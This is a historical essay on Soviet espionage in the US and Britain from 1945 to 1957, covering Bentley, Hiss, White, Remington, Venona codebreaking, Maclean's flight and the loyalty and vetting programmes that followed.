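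Bentley's confession hurt the Soviet service, though it led to no arrests. Within sixteen days of her starting to talk, Moscow had cut contact with many of its American agents, and much of the damage lasted. In a December 1949 report, which History News Network reproduces, Gorsky was still complaining that the American station had not resumed contact with agents nobody had exposed.

### Konstantin Volkov in Istanbul

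Philby had already suppressed one warning that autumn. Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer under cover as a vice-consul in Istanbul, wrote to the British consulate in late August 1945 asking for an urgent appointment. The British vice-consul thought the letter was a prank. On 4 September Volkov came in person with his wife and offered to name Soviet agents in London in return for £27,500 and safe passage to Cyprus. John Reed, the diplomat who interpreted for him, recalled Volkov saying that two were in the Foreign Office and one headed a counter-espionage organisation.

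Volkov believed Moscow was reading British ciphers, so he insisted that the British not cable his offer to London. It went by diplomatic bag and took over a week to reach the head of SIS, who gave it to Philby as the obvious expert. Philby recognised himself in the description and warned his Soviet contact. He then took about three weeks to get to Istanbul. By then Soviet officers had put the Volkovs on a plane to Moscow, Volkov in heavy bandages, and nobody in the West saw them again.

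Philby blamed the slow courier, a dispute over whether SIS or the Foreign Office should handle the case, and tapped telephone lines in Turkey. These excuses were plausible enough to keep him in his job. Volkov had protected his offer against codebreakers but could not know that it would reach one of the men he meant to name. SIS could have reduced the risk by sending somebody already in Turkey to question Volkov at once. Two months later, SIS was still sending Philby reports about Soviet defectors.

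### Harry Dexter White

White was the most senior serving official Bentley accused. He had helped to design the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as an assistant to the Secretary of the Treasury, and he became an Assistant Secretary in 1945. Chambers had named him to Raymond Murphy that March, so Bentley's was at least the second warning about him. But her evidence against White was second-hand, because she had never met him and knew about him from Silvermaster and Ludwig Ullmann, the Treasury official who photographed the papers.

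Hoover named White in his letter of 8 November 1945. In January 1946 President Truman nominated White to represent the United States at the IMF. On 1 February Hoover sent the White House a detailed memorandum about White, with a covering letter that the CIA reprints. He wrote that White was allegedly a valuable helper of a Soviet underground organisation. He added that a Canadian source expected Britain and Canada to support White for the top post at the IMF or the World Bank, where he could influence financial negotiations worldwide.

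Hoover made no recommendation in his covering letter and ended by saying only that he thought the White House would find the Canadian comments interesting. The Senate confirmed White on 6 February, five days after the date of the letter, and Truman let the appointment stand. White left the Treasury that spring and resigned from the Fund in 1947. He denied everything before HUAC on 13 August 1948 and died of a heart attack three days later.

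The case became a public quarrel in November 1953, when Herbert Brownell, President Eisenhower's Attorney General, said in a speech that Truman had promoted White although the FBI had reported that he was a spy. Truman at first said he did not remember such a report and that he had fired White on learning he was disloyal. In fact White had resigned, and Truman had expressed regret when he accepted the resignation. Ten days after the speech, Truman explained in a broadcast that he had received the report but had let the appointment go ahead so as not to alert the other suspects. The next day Brownell took Hoover's letter to a Senate subcommittee and read it out with facts from the report, according to Time's *The White Case Record*. Hoover testified that he had never agreed to such a plan.

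Brownell was right that the White House had received a warning before the nomination, and a much fuller one before the vote. He was less fair in treating the accusation as proven, since Hoover had written "allegedly". Truman's second explanation is more believable than his first, because the FBI was trying to keep its investigation secret. But Truman could have withdrawn the nomination on a pretext, or given White a less influential job. By February the secrecy served little purpose, since Moscow had known about the investigation for more than two months.

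Later evidence supports Bentley's basic claim. Benson and Warner report that the FBI concluded in 1950 that White was the source called "Jurist" in decrypted Soviet cables. Whether he knew he was helping Soviet intelligence is harder to establish. According to Vassiliev, Moscow believed in May 1944 that White had knowingly worked for Soviet military intelligence from 1935 to 1940. Its Washington station soon sent a different account, from Golos, in which White gave information to a relative, a doctor, believing that it was for the American Communists, and threw him out on learning that the doctor worked for Soviet intelligence. If even White's Soviet contacts were unsure, Truman could not have settled the question in five days, but he could have postponed the appointment without settling it.

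It is hard to measure how quickly the government acted against White because he moved to another influential post when he left the Treasury, about six months after Hoover's first letter. He held no official American post from some time in 1947. Silvermaster was still working at the Treasury in February 1946, and in October, eleven months after Hoover had put him at the head of the list, he was running a division of the War Assets Administration. The FBI had investigated almost immediately, but neither it nor the White House quickly removed the main suspects from government work. Sending them home, as the Foreign Office had done with King, would have conflicted with watching them in the hope of gathering evidence.

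### How reliable was she?

Bentley was generally reliable about who had worked with her. The list of contacts she wrote for the Soviet service in January 1945 has seventeen names, and ten of them also appear among the forty-one that Philby sent in December. Her Soviet readers could check every entry in the January list, and she had no reason to invent American spies for them. More of the January names appear in her full account, because Philby's list was incomplete. It omits Harold Glasser of the Treasury, for example, who is on her January list and, according to Time, in the FBI report that Brownell used in 1953.

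Other details also hold up. In August 1948, News Letter's *Through the Archives* (1948) reported her testimony that a Russian diplomat called "Al" had paid her £500 in October 1945. That was then worth about $2,000, the sum Gorsky told Moscow he had given her. She also told the grand jury that an aide to Roosevelt had warned the Soviets that Americans were about to break their code. Codebreakers were working on it, and the Venona decrypts later confirmed much of her account.

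The FBI's assessment of Bentley's account in October 1946 was almost too enthusiastic. The Bureau had found no invented people among those she named and no materially inaccurate statements. It had also found a well-equipped darkroom in Silvermaster's basement, where she said it was, but this showed only that she knew the house and couldn't establish what he had photographed there two years earlier.

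She was also less able to say what each source had known. In May 1944, Major Duncan Lee of the OSS told her he was afraid his information was going to the Soviet Union. Bentley assured him it was going to Browder, and he agreed to continue. Lee was still giving away his government's secrets, but at least for a time she had lied to him about who received them. Her evidence could therefore be accurate about a leak but leave the agent's intent uncertain.

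Bentley embellished her story as she repeated it. She first described some information about synthetic rubber as vague and probably worthless, but later called it "super-secret". She claimed, apparently with much exaggeration, to have known in advance about the Doolittle air raid on Japan and the D-Day landings. Years after her first statements, she also said she had arranged through White for the Treasury to give Moscow the plates for printing occupation currency in Germany. Two historians, Kathryn Olmsted and Bruce Craig, thought she had made this up, but a Soviet memorandum published in 2002 credited White with obtaining the plates on Soviet instructions passed through Silvermaster. The memorandum supports her claim that White was involved, but it does not establish that she had the role she claimed.

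Bentley invented some of her stories before she became a witness. Golen notes that she falsely claimed in her memoir to be related to Roger Sherman, who signed the Declaration of Independence, but she had already told the Soviet service this in an autobiography, probably written in 1944. Golen also suspects her of inventing conversations with Juliet Poyntz, a spy who had since died, to make herself look innocent. The dialogue in the memoir certainly sounds invented, but Bentley did not make up the outline of the story for American readers. In the same Soviet autobiography, she wrote that Poyntz had tried to get her drunk and had told her that a woman in this work might have to sleep with men for information.

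Bentley's sex shaped how people received her account. Newspapers called her a "blond queen" or described her figure, and the *New Yorker* writer A. J. Liebling mocked her as the "Nutmeg Mata Hari". Golen argues that the American public saw former Communist women as either cold seductresses or naive girls, and that Bentley chose to play the naive girl. This was a poor choice for a witness, because any informed opponent could point out that she had run agents in several departments. William Remington, a government economist who sued her for libel, hired detectives to look into her drinking, depression and love affairs, which bore on her character but not on whether he had given her documents. NBC, which had broadcast her accusation, settled his suit for $10,000.

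Bentley's drinking was a problem for the FBI, which had to keep her fit to testify. In 1952 she refused to leave one of its offices until it paid her debts and raised her pay. But the FBI had believed her in 1945, so her reputation does not explain why its agents found so little. The Soviet service made the more serious mistake about her. Its officers blamed her threats on drink, nerves and the lack of a husband, and she carried them out nearly six weeks after their report of the drunken meeting.

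### The grand jury

Bentley had brought no documents. She had handed the films to her Soviet contacts and, unlike Chambers, had not hidden any material for herself. Her account also ended with her removal from the network, and the FBI conceded in its 1946 memorandum that events already several years old would be hard to prove. Its agents tapped telephones, but courts would not accept the wiretaps as evidence. To prosecute for espionage, the FBI needed either to catch a suspect handing over secrets, which was very unlikely after Moscow's orders, or to get another confession.

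Attorney General Tom Clark had little hope of indictments but still put the case before a federal grand jury in New York, the same jury that heard Hiss deny knowing Chambers. From 1947 it called dozens of the people Bentley had named, and she testified several times herself. Many of the accused refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and others denied her story. In July 1948 the jury indicted twelve leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government, but it charged nobody with espionage.

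## 1948–1951: The evidence that finally led to action

The grand jury charged nobody with espionage, but Bentley soon testified publicly before HUAC, on 31 July 1948, and Chambers followed on 3 August. Neither brought documents. Prosecutors eventually won convictions against two of the officials Bentley and Chambers had named, Alger Hiss and William Remington, and in 1951 British investigators identified Krivitsky's "Imperial Council" source as Donald Maclean. In all three cases, the decisive evidence went beyond the defector's word.

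### The 1948 hearings

The accused responded much as they had before the grand jury. Silvermaster called Bentley a "neurotic liar" and then cited his right not to incriminate himself. Duncan Lee admitted knowing her, but only socially. According to Benson and Warner, Democrats and many officials dismissed the testimony as hearsay and innuendo, and Truman, who was fighting for re-election, called the hearings a "red herring". Some of the charges were indeed hearsay, including those against Harry Dexter White, whom Bentley had never met.

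Hiss appeared before the committee on 5 August and swore that he had never known a man called Whittaker Chambers. He made such a good impression that several members wanted to drop the matter. Richard Nixon, then a first-term congressman, persuaded them to find out whether the two men had known each other, which was much easier to check than whether Hiss had been a Communist. Chambers privately gave the committee many details about the Hisses' home life. He said, for example, that they were keen birdwatchers and had been thrilled to see a prothonotary warbler by the Potomac. On 16 August a congressman casually asked Hiss about the bird, and Hiss said he had seen one.

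Hiss now remembered a freelance writer called George Crosley, who had rented his apartment in the mid-1930s. The next day he met Chambers face to face and identified him as Crosley. The committee had shown that the two men had known each other, but it had no evidence that Hiss had done anything wrong.

### The papers and the trials

Hiss challenged Chambers to repeat his accusation outside Congress, where he would have no protection from a libel suit. On 27 August Chambers said on the radio that Hiss had been a Communist and might still be one. Hiss sued him a month later.

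Chambers now needed proof to defend himself. When Hiss's lawyers asked Chambers whether he had any letters or papers from Hiss, he went to Brooklyn for the envelope he had left with his wife's nephew ten years earlier. On 17 November he produced four notes in Hiss's handwriting and sixty-five typed pages that copied or summarised State Department documents from early 1938. He held back the microfilm until 2 December, when he led HUAC's investigators to a hollowed-out pumpkin on his Maryland farm. Some of the film was worthless, but two strips showed State Department papers.

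The documents also contradicted Chambers's own testimony. In October he had sworn to the grand jury that he knew of no espionage, and the Justice Department considered charging him with perjury too. If Hiss had not sued, Chambers might well have kept the papers hidden for good.

On 15 December the grand jury indicted Hiss on two counts of perjury. It accused him of lying when he said that he had never given Chambers government documents and had not seen Chambers after 1 January 1937. Prosecutors could not charge him with espionage because the time limit was three years and the papers dated from 1938. Federal law did not allow a perjury conviction on one witness's uncorroborated testimony, so Chambers's testimony would not have been enough without the papers.

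The first trial ended in July 1949 with the jury split eight to four in favour of conviction. A second jury found Hiss guilty on both counts on 21 January 1950, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison, of which he served less than four. The verdict protected no secrets, because Hiss had left the State Department three years earlier.

### The dispute over Hiss

Hiss maintained his innocence until he died in 1996, and some writers still defend him. The strongest evidence at his trials came from an FBI examiner, who testified that almost all the typed pages came from the same machine as letters Hiss's wife had typed at home. Hiss's lawyers found what they believed was the family's old Woodstock typewriter, but this did not help them much. They later argued that somebody had built or altered a typewriter to frame him, but the courts rejected this. The handwritten notes are harder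 to explain as forgeries, and Hiss accepted that most of them were his. He said they were ordinary notes for briefing his superior and that somebody must have stolen them.

The later argument is mostly about a decrypted Soviet cable of 30 March 1945 concerning an agent with the cover name "Ales". The second volume of Benson's internal history of Venona, written for the National Security Agency (NSA), prints the text. According to the cable, Ales had worked for Soviet military intelligence continuously since 1935 and led a small group, mostly of relatives. After the Yalta conference he went to Moscow, where a senior Soviet official, apparently Andrei Vyshinsky, passed on the service's thanks. Hiss was at Yalta and then flew to Moscow with a small American party, and Chambers had said that Hiss's brother Donald belonged to the same underground. By June 1950 the FBI had concluded that Ales was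 probably Hiss.

Benson thinks the identification is right but acknowledges unresolved questions. According to the cable, Ales supplied only military information, which is odd for a diplomat. It also mentions a contact called "Pol", whom nobody has firmly identified. Another cable, from September 1943, refers to someone "from the State Department by the name of HISS". The KGB's Washington station had sent the Ales cable, but the 1943 cable came from military intelligence, which would normally have used a cover name for its own agent. Benson suggests that the New York station may not have known about him.

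In *John Lowenthal (I)*, one of Hiss's lawyers says it is wrong to claim that Venona confirms Hiss's guilt, and stresses that the FBI identified him as Ales only tentatively. Hiss's defenders have also argued that the sentence about Moscow refers to Vyshinsky's journey, not Ales's. That reading is strained, since a Soviet official's return to Moscow was hardly news.

Both sides also argue over Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive, which include a 1949 list of failed agents drawn up by Anatoly Gorsky. The list puts Hiss in a group headed by Chambers, whom it calls a traitor. *"Gorsky's List" (I)*, an annotated version on the website that defends Hiss, objects that nothing in the notes explains why the security service would list a group that had belonged to military intelligence. The objection is fair, particularly as Gorsky was writing after a year of newspaper coverage of the case. But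 Vassiliev also copied reports from 1936, too early to be influenced by that coverage, in which a Soviet agent complains that Hiss had tried to recruit one of her own contacts, Noel Field. Together, the typed pages, the notes and the Soviet records make it very likely that Hiss spied in the 1930s. The evidence that he was still spying in 1945 is weaker and depends mainly on the Ales cable.

### William Remington

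William Remington, the economist who sued Bentley for libel, was a junior official who had worked at the War Production Board. He admitted meeting her and giving her information during the war, but said he had thought she was a journalist and had told her nothing secret. By 1948 he was at the Commerce Department, helping to control exports to the Soviet bloc. He was suspended that summer, more than two and a half years after Bentley named him, and a loyalty board cleared him the following February.

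The case against William Remington changed in 1950, when his former wife, Ann, told a new grand jury that he had been a Communist and had knowingly given Bentley secret information. Prosecutors charged him with perjury for denying that he had ever belonged to the Party. A jury convicted him in February 1951, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the judge had not explained clearly enough what counted as membership. The government then charged him with lying at his own trial. In January 1953 a second jury found that he had lied when he denied giving Bentley secrets and knowing of a Communist youth group at his college. He received a three-year prison sentence, and fellow prisoners beat him to death in November 1954.

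Ann Remington was the second witness that the perjury rule required, and her evidence was legally independent of Bentley's, but the grand jury obtained it in a troubling way. She at first refused to answer some questions, and after hours in the room she said that she was tired and hungry. The foreman, who had been helping Bentley with her memoir, pressed her to go on. When the appeal court upheld the second conviction, Judge Learned Hand dissented because he thought the examination had gone beyond what was permissible.

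### How Venona worked

Bentley and Chambers never knew that American codebreakers were already finding evidence about the people they had named. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* explains that the commercial companies that carried Soviet telegrams kept copies for the authorities. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, the US Army had been storing them since 1939. It began to study them in February 1943 at Arlington Hall, a former girls' school in Virginia.

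Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each word or phrase into a four-digit number. They then hid these numbers by adding random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had copies of. This method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice. But early in 1942, for unknown reasons, the Soviet printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads.

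A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose the code for a phrase is 4821 and the next digits on the pad are 7395. The clerk adds each pair of digits without carrying, so that 8 plus 3 gives 1, and sends 1116, from which an eavesdropper can learn nothing. Now suppose another clerk uses a duplicate of the same page to encipher 2057 and sends 9342. If a codebreaker subtracts the second message from the first without borrowing, the pad digits cancel out and leave 2874, which is also the difference between 4821 and 2057. He still knows neither original number, but if he can work out one, he can calculate the other.

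Some of the duplicate pages had gone to the Soviet trade mission, whose telegrams about wartime supplies made up more than half the traffic. This gave the codebreakers many pairs of messages to compare. They still had to reconstruct the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, did this by working out the meaning of one number after another. Late in 1946 he solved the table Soviet clerks used to spell out English names, and he soon read a 1944 message listing scientists working on the atomic bomb.

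How much he and his colleagues could read depended heavily on when and where the Russians had sent a message. The table gives Benson's figures for KGB messages from New York to Moscow.

| Year | Sent (estimate) | At least partly translated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 2% |
| 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |

The codebreakers translated only 36 of the KGB Washington station's 2,338 messages from 1945. They could read KGB traffic with London from only one week, in September 1945. An agent's chance of escaping notice therefore depended little on how careful he was.

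The messages also concealed most agents behind cover names. To identify an agent, investigators collected everything the cables revealed about the person, such as a job, a journey or an illness, and looked for somebody whose life matched. Robert Lamphere of the FBI began working on this full-time with Gardner in October 1948. That December they identified "Sima" as Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, partly because a cable mentioned her transfer to Washington. By mid-1952, according to Benson (1995), in the first volume of the same history, the FBI had found about 65 Americans in the traffic who were working for the KGB, but investigators never identified 322 of the 543 cover names in the New York traffic. According to the history, a name in the traffic is not certain proof of involvement, since Soviet officers gave cover names to public figures such as Churchill and sometimes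 discussed people they never recruited.

### The search for "Homer"

By the beginning of 1949 Gardner had found that several of the Washington messages quoted telegrams between the Foreign Office and the British embassy, and that these messages began with the words "Material G". In a paper of 1 February he considered whether the G stood for a category of document, the ambassador, Lord Halifax (whose name begins with a G in Russian), or the source's name. He did not yet connect it with a New York message from September 1944 in which an agent called "Homer", or "Gomer" in Russian, reported that Churchill and Roosevelt were about to meet in Quebec.

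The first priority was to find the original telegrams, because a codebreaker who has the full text of a stolen document can use it to recover more of the message. Benson considers this priority reasonable. Finding the thief was harder, because hundreds of people had worked at the embassy during the war and many could have seen its telegrams. Philby wrote in his memoir that the FBI sent him reams of paper about the embassy's cleaners.

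British agencies also disagreed about who should run the inquiry. Coldspur's *Dick White's Devilish Plot* says that White, a senior MI5 officer, wanted it for his own service, but the codebreakers, SIS and the Foreign Office all thought they had a claim to it. The first serious suspect was Alexander Halpern, who had worked for British intelligence in New York. Coldspur adds that the British were slow to share their conclusions with the Americans, and sometimes with their own staff.

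New decryption brought the big advances. In August 1950 Carolyn Gray, an American codebreaker, recovered a passage saying that "G." had been entrusted with deciphering a confidential telegram from Churchill to Roosevelt. Her colleagues immediately suspected that G. was a person and the source of Material G. Very few people handled such telegrams, so the passage should have ruled out most of the staff. In March 1951 the codebreakers concluded that G., Gomer and a third version of the name, "Gommer", were the same agent.

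By April the investigators had a shortlist of nine men. That month another passage, from June 1944, showed that Homer was about to travel to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying with her mother. Maclean had arrived in Washington in the spring of 1944, and his American wife, Melinda, was then pregnant and living with her mother in New York. According to the government's 1955 white paper, the list had shrunk to two or three names by mid-April. By the beginning of May only Maclean was left.

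Investigators went back to Krivitsky's clues during the search, though it is hard to say how much this helped. In 1951 MI5 checked who had received the SIS paper that he had recognised eleven years earlier. Philby claimed in his memoir that he had suggested comparing Krivitsky's description with the list of diplomats who had served in Washington. He knew that Maclean was in danger and wanted to look helpful if the worst happened. According to Philby, the comparison first led MI5 to Paul Gore-Booth, who had been at Eton and Oxford, the same wrong clue that had pointed to Colville Barclay in 1940. Philby is an unreliable witness, but the story is plausible. Investigators finally identified Maclean through his wife's pregnancy, which Krivitsky could not have known about.

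The Foreign Office had more recent reasons to worry about Maclean. In Cairo, where he was one of the embassy's senior diplomats, he broke a colleague's leg while drunk, and in May 1950 he wrecked a flat belonging to American embassy staff. Lomas and Murphy, in *The Foreign Office 'Thought Police'*, found that his superiors blamed drink and overwork and sent him home for treatment. Nobody told the Security Department, which was set up only in 1946, until nearly ten months after his recall. By then the Foreign Office had put him in charge of its American Department. White said afterwards that Maclean would have come under suspicion somewhat earlier if the Personnel and Security departments had shared what they knew. His drunkenness might have moved him up a list of names that investigators already had, even though it didn't prove treason.

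### The flight

MI5 began to follow Maclean in London, and the Foreign Office kept its most secret papers from him. Although it had suspended King, the Foreign Office did not suspend Maclean because that would have warned him. MI5 hoped to see him meet a Soviet officer. If that failed, it would have to persuade him to confess. The watchers did not cover his house in Surrey because they thought he would notice them in the countryside.

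Philby had known about the search from the start. An SIS colleague briefed him on Homer in September 1949, before he left for Washington as the service's representative, and from then on he saw Venona translations regularly. When the embassy sent Guy Burgess home in disgrace in the spring of 1951, Philby used him to carry a warning. On Friday 25 May, Maclean's thirty-eighth birthday, Burgess arrived at Maclean's house in Surrey. After dinner the two men drove to Southampton and caught the night boat to France. That day Foreign Secretary Herbert Morrison had approved a plan to question Maclean, probably in June. According to Coldspur, Prime Minister Clement Attlee did not learn that the two men had gone until 11 June.

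Maclean lost his access to secrets eleven years and three months after Krivitsky described him to Jane Archer, and a little over two years after Gardner's paper. He chose to leave, but he would probably have stayed if the investigators had not been so close.

### Why the cables stayed out of court

Using the cables at trial would have required a codebreaker to explain the method in public, and the defence could have demanded to see messages that were still secret. A court might also have excluded the cables as hearsay, because they recorded what one Soviet officer told another. Many were full of gaps, and a good lawyer could have attacked the inference that a cover name referred to the defendant. The FBI therefore used Venona to identify suspects and then looked for a confession, a witness or a document that it could show to a jury.

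This sometimes worked well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the decrypts had exposed as an atomic spy, confessed in January 1950. But when FBI agents questioned Theodore Hall, who had also spied on the bomb project, he admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him. Coplon was tried twice, and neither jury heard about the cables. According to Benson and Warner, Lamphere had to testify that a "confidential informant" had led the FBI to suspect her. Both juries convicted her, but appeal courts overturned the verdicts.

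Moscow knew about the codebreaking long before the American public did. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist at Arlington Hall, had watched Gardner extract the names of the atomic scientists. In 1950 a former Soviet agent told the FBI that Weisband had been his handler. Weisband later spent a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons, but he never faced an espionage charge. Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, told Benson that his agency was quite content with this, because an espionage trial would have exposed its work.

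Benson and Warner think the secrecy was reasonable at the time, with a war in Korea and a wider one possible. Their argument is persuasive for 1950 but less so for later years, since Philby read the translations until mid-1951 and had presumably told Moscow how much the Americans could read.

Secrecy also left the public to argue about Bentley and Chambers without the best evidence. By 1950 the FBI had matched White, and probably Hiss, to cover names in the cables, but Truman kept insisting that the Republicans had invented the issue. There is no firm evidence that anyone had told him about Venona. People who thought the accused were innocent could not see what the government knew, and Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies could accuse almost anyone without fear that officials would publish the real evidence. Even many intelligence officers, who had no access to the decrypts, came to see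 the spy cases as hysteria. Bentley died in 1963, and the government did not begin to release the cables until 1995.

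## 1947–1957: Vetting, loyalty checks and false accusations

The British and American governments had begun to check their own staff before a jury convicted Hiss and before Maclean fled by boat to France. The Foreign Office opened a Security Department in October 1946, and President Truman ordered a loyalty programme for the federal civil service in March 1947. The two scandals led both governments to make their checks stricter. Chambers and Bentley had named people they knew from the network, but the new checks started without a suspect, and officials searched the records of very large numbers of people for signs of possible disloyalty.

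### Truman's loyalty programme

Igor Gouzenko's defection led to a Canadian inquiry, which reported in June 1946 that communist sympathies were the main reason Canadian officials had spied. According to a counterintelligence history from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, this finding made employees' opinions a more important security issue in Washington. That November the Republicans won control of Congress after campaigning against Communists in government. About two weeks later, Truman appointed a commission on employee loyalty.

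The commission never found out how large the problem was. Attorney General Tom Clark estimated that the government employed two dozen Communists, but argued that even one disloyal person was a serious threat. D. M. Ladd of the FBI spoke of a "substantial number" but declined to say how many names the bureau had on file, although it had held Bentley's list for a year. Truman wrote on 28 February 1947 that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned", but he signed the order three weeks later. Goldstein (2006) argues in *Prelude to McCarthyism* that Truman's concern was probably more political than substantive.

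The order, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, covered about two million civilian employees and all applicants, whether or not the job involved secrets. Departments sent their employees' names to the FBI, which checked them against its files. For applicants, investigators also consulted military intelligence, HUAC, local police, schools and former employers. If they found anything "derogatory", they investigated fully.

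A loyalty board in the employee's own department then considered whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal. The order did not define "disloyal". Spying counted as evidence, but so did "sympathetic association" with any organisation the Attorney General considered subversive. Clark published a list of about 90 such organisations in December 1947 without giving any of them a hearing. According to the American National Archives' *“Undesirable” Groups and Federal Employees* (2015), an employee could come under investigation for being on a listed group's mailing list.

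Accused employees could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and appeal, but they usually could not find out who had accused them. The order let the FBI withhold informants' names, and Goldstein writes that most charges were extremely vague and based on FBI information. Hoover had a reasonable motive for withholding names, because an informant inside the Communist Party was useless once the Party knew about him. But the board had to rely on the FBI's description of an informant to judge whether he was a well-placed witness or a neighbour with a grudge.

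In April 1951 Truman tightened the standard to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450* explains that this in effect shifted the burden of proof to the employee. In 1953 President Eisenhower made security the main test, so a loyal person could lose a job for drinking or for being homosexual. He also abolished the central Loyalty Review Board and left the decisions to individual departments. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) describes one result: the State Department cleared an official named Wolf Ladejinsky, and the Department of Agriculture then suspended him.

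Published totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports Clark's early figures. The journalist Clay Risen's total in Politico covers the whole of Truman's programme, and the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* includes the first Eisenhower years.

| Source | Period | People or checks | FBI investigations | Resigned or withdrew | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
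| Time | First years | 2.1 million | 6,344 | 883 | 59 recommended |
| Risen | Truman's programme | 4.76 million | 26,236 | 6,828 | 560 |
| Truman Library | 1947–1956 | Over 5 million | Not given | About 12,000 | About 2,700 |

In the early figures, 44 of the people under investigation only shared a name with a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal, about one in nineteen.

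According to Risen, Truman's programme did not discover a single spy. Its defenders said it deterred spying, which is possible but impossible to measure. By the time it began in 1947, many of Bentley's agents had left the government and Moscow had broken off contact with others. But there were still agents to find, such as Judith Coplon in Clark's own department. William Remington's case was even more awkward, because a loyalty board knew of Bentley's specific accusation and still cleared him.

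The programme also focused on agents with Communist ties, who were becoming rare. According to ODNI's history, Soviet intelligence no longer recruited extensively through the Communist Party by the mid-1950s. An agent recruited for money, with no political past, would have passed most of the checks.

### The Foreign Office "Thought Police"

Before the war one man, whom a colleague recorded only as Mr Cheeseman, looked after the Foreign Office's codebooks, locks and safes around the world. In 1940 Cadogan appointed William Codrington as security chief, with no salary and no permanent staff. Lomas and Murphy show that little changed. In July 1945, when Maclean was working at the Washington embassy, a report on its cipher room described a clerk working alone at night with the door unlocked, and a burglar alarm that was always out of order.

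The Security Department was a serious attempt to improve security. Its first head, George Carey-Foster, was an RAF officer with no experience of security work. By 1951 the department had six staff, and it could advise other departments but mostly could not instruct them. To check new recruits, the Foreign Office relied on "negative vetting", in which MI5 looked up a name in its registry and reported anything adverse. This could only catch people who had already come to MI5's attention. The Personnel Department handled the results until October 1949.

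Many diplomats disliked even these modest checks. When Francis Thompson, a former detective, became security officer at the Washington embassy in 1948, he found official boxes lying in corridors and met "non-cooperation, deliberate delay, and obstruction". One senior ambassador did not report a member of his staff whose conduct was already causing concern, because he assumed everyone in London knew the man too well to need telling. Arthur de la Mare, who succeeded Carey-Foster, called his department the "Thought Police" and felt that colleagues regarded him as a Judas. The diplomats had a point, since an embassy whose staff inform on one another is unlikely to work well, but their reticence kept widely known concerns out of the files. Gladwyn Jebb, who had long thought Guy Burgess a deplorable choice for the Foreign Service, admitted in 1951 that he had never told anyone officially.

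Friendship protected Burgess in another way. In January 1950 Carey-Foster asked Guy Liddell, by then deputy head of MI5, about prosecuting Burgess for leaking secrets in conversation. Liddell, an old friend of Burgess, replied that Burgess was not the sort of person to leak secrets deliberately. The Foreign Office reprimanded Burgess and transferred him to Washington.

After Burgess and Maclean disappeared, Cadogan came out of retirement to chair an inquiry, which reported in November 1951. His committee found that the Foreign Office had vetted fewer than half of its existing senior branch and that negative checks on the two men had found nothing against them. It recommended extending positive vetting, in which investigators look into a person's background and character, to the whole branch and to senior executive staff. It also wanted reports on every official at least every two years, and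 told the Personnel and Security departments to keep no secrets from each other.

These recommendations dealt directly with what had gone wrong over Maclean's behaviour in Cairo, and in February 1952 the Foreign Office agreed to more vetting. Cadogan himself was less impressed, writing in his diary that the report "doesn't help much very effectively".

### The cost of weak accusations

John S. Service was one of several American diplomats in China who correctly predicted that the Communists would win the civil war there. After Mao's victory in 1949, their critics treated the forecast as a sign of sympathy with the Communists. Service had also been indiscreet in lending copies of his reports to the editor of a left-wing magazine in 1945, though a grand jury declined to indict him. Handler (2026) recounts in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* that the State Department cleared Service,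 but the Loyalty Review Board overruled it in 1951 because of "reasonable doubt", and he lost his job. In June 1957 the Supreme Court decided in his favour because the department had broken its own rules and the board had exceeded its powers. The Court did not rule on his loyalty, and the board had found only reasonable doubt about it, not that he was disloyal.

Others lost their posts on even weaker grounds. The Air Force removed Lieutenant Milo Radulovich because his sister was allegedly a Communist, and the Navy suspended a cartographer, Abraham Chasanow, over rumours about his politics. According to the Crimson, officials corrected such mistakes only after embarrassing public protests. The Veterans Administration fired James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the war, because he had belonged to the Socialist Workers Party. The party was on Clark's list, but it was anti-Stalinist and therefore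 unlikely to contain Soviet agents.

Truman's programme also harmed people it did not dismiss. Twelve times as many people resigned or withdrew as were dismissed, and nobody knows how many of them had anything to hide. The lawyer Lloyd Garrison said that even an employee whom the board cleared was "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come, perhaps forever".

Both governments also used security as a reason to exclude homosexuals. A Senate committee declared them unsuitable for federal employment in December 1950, and Cadogan's committee said they might cause scandal or give in to blackmail. Blackmail was a real danger while homosexual acts were illegal, but the threat of dismissal made it worse by giving people more to lose. Burgess was a poor example of this danger because his colleagues already knew he was homosexual. Lomas and Murphy suggest that the issue was a convenient scapegoat,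 drawing attention away from what the Foreign Office had known about both men and failed to report. The British ban lasted until 1991.

In the United States, the label "security risk" made it hard to tell private conduct from treason. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* cites an official count of 8,008 people labeled security risks who had left federal employment, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty. In 1957 a government commission proposed treating these cases as questions of suitability where possible, to spare people "an unjust stigma of disloyalty", as quoted in *Chairman's Foreword*.

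Senator Joseph McCarthy made the confusion worse. On 9 February 1950, less than three weeks after Hiss's conviction, he announced in Wheeling, West Virginia, that he had a list of 205 Communists in the State Department. West Virginia Archives and History's *Excerpts From Senate Proceedings* preserves his message to Truman, in which he gave a much lower figure. He also claimed that a screening board had recommended about 300 employees for discharge, writing, "While the records are not available to me, I know absolutely". McCarthy was presenting a screening board's doubts as proof that Communists were at work in the department.

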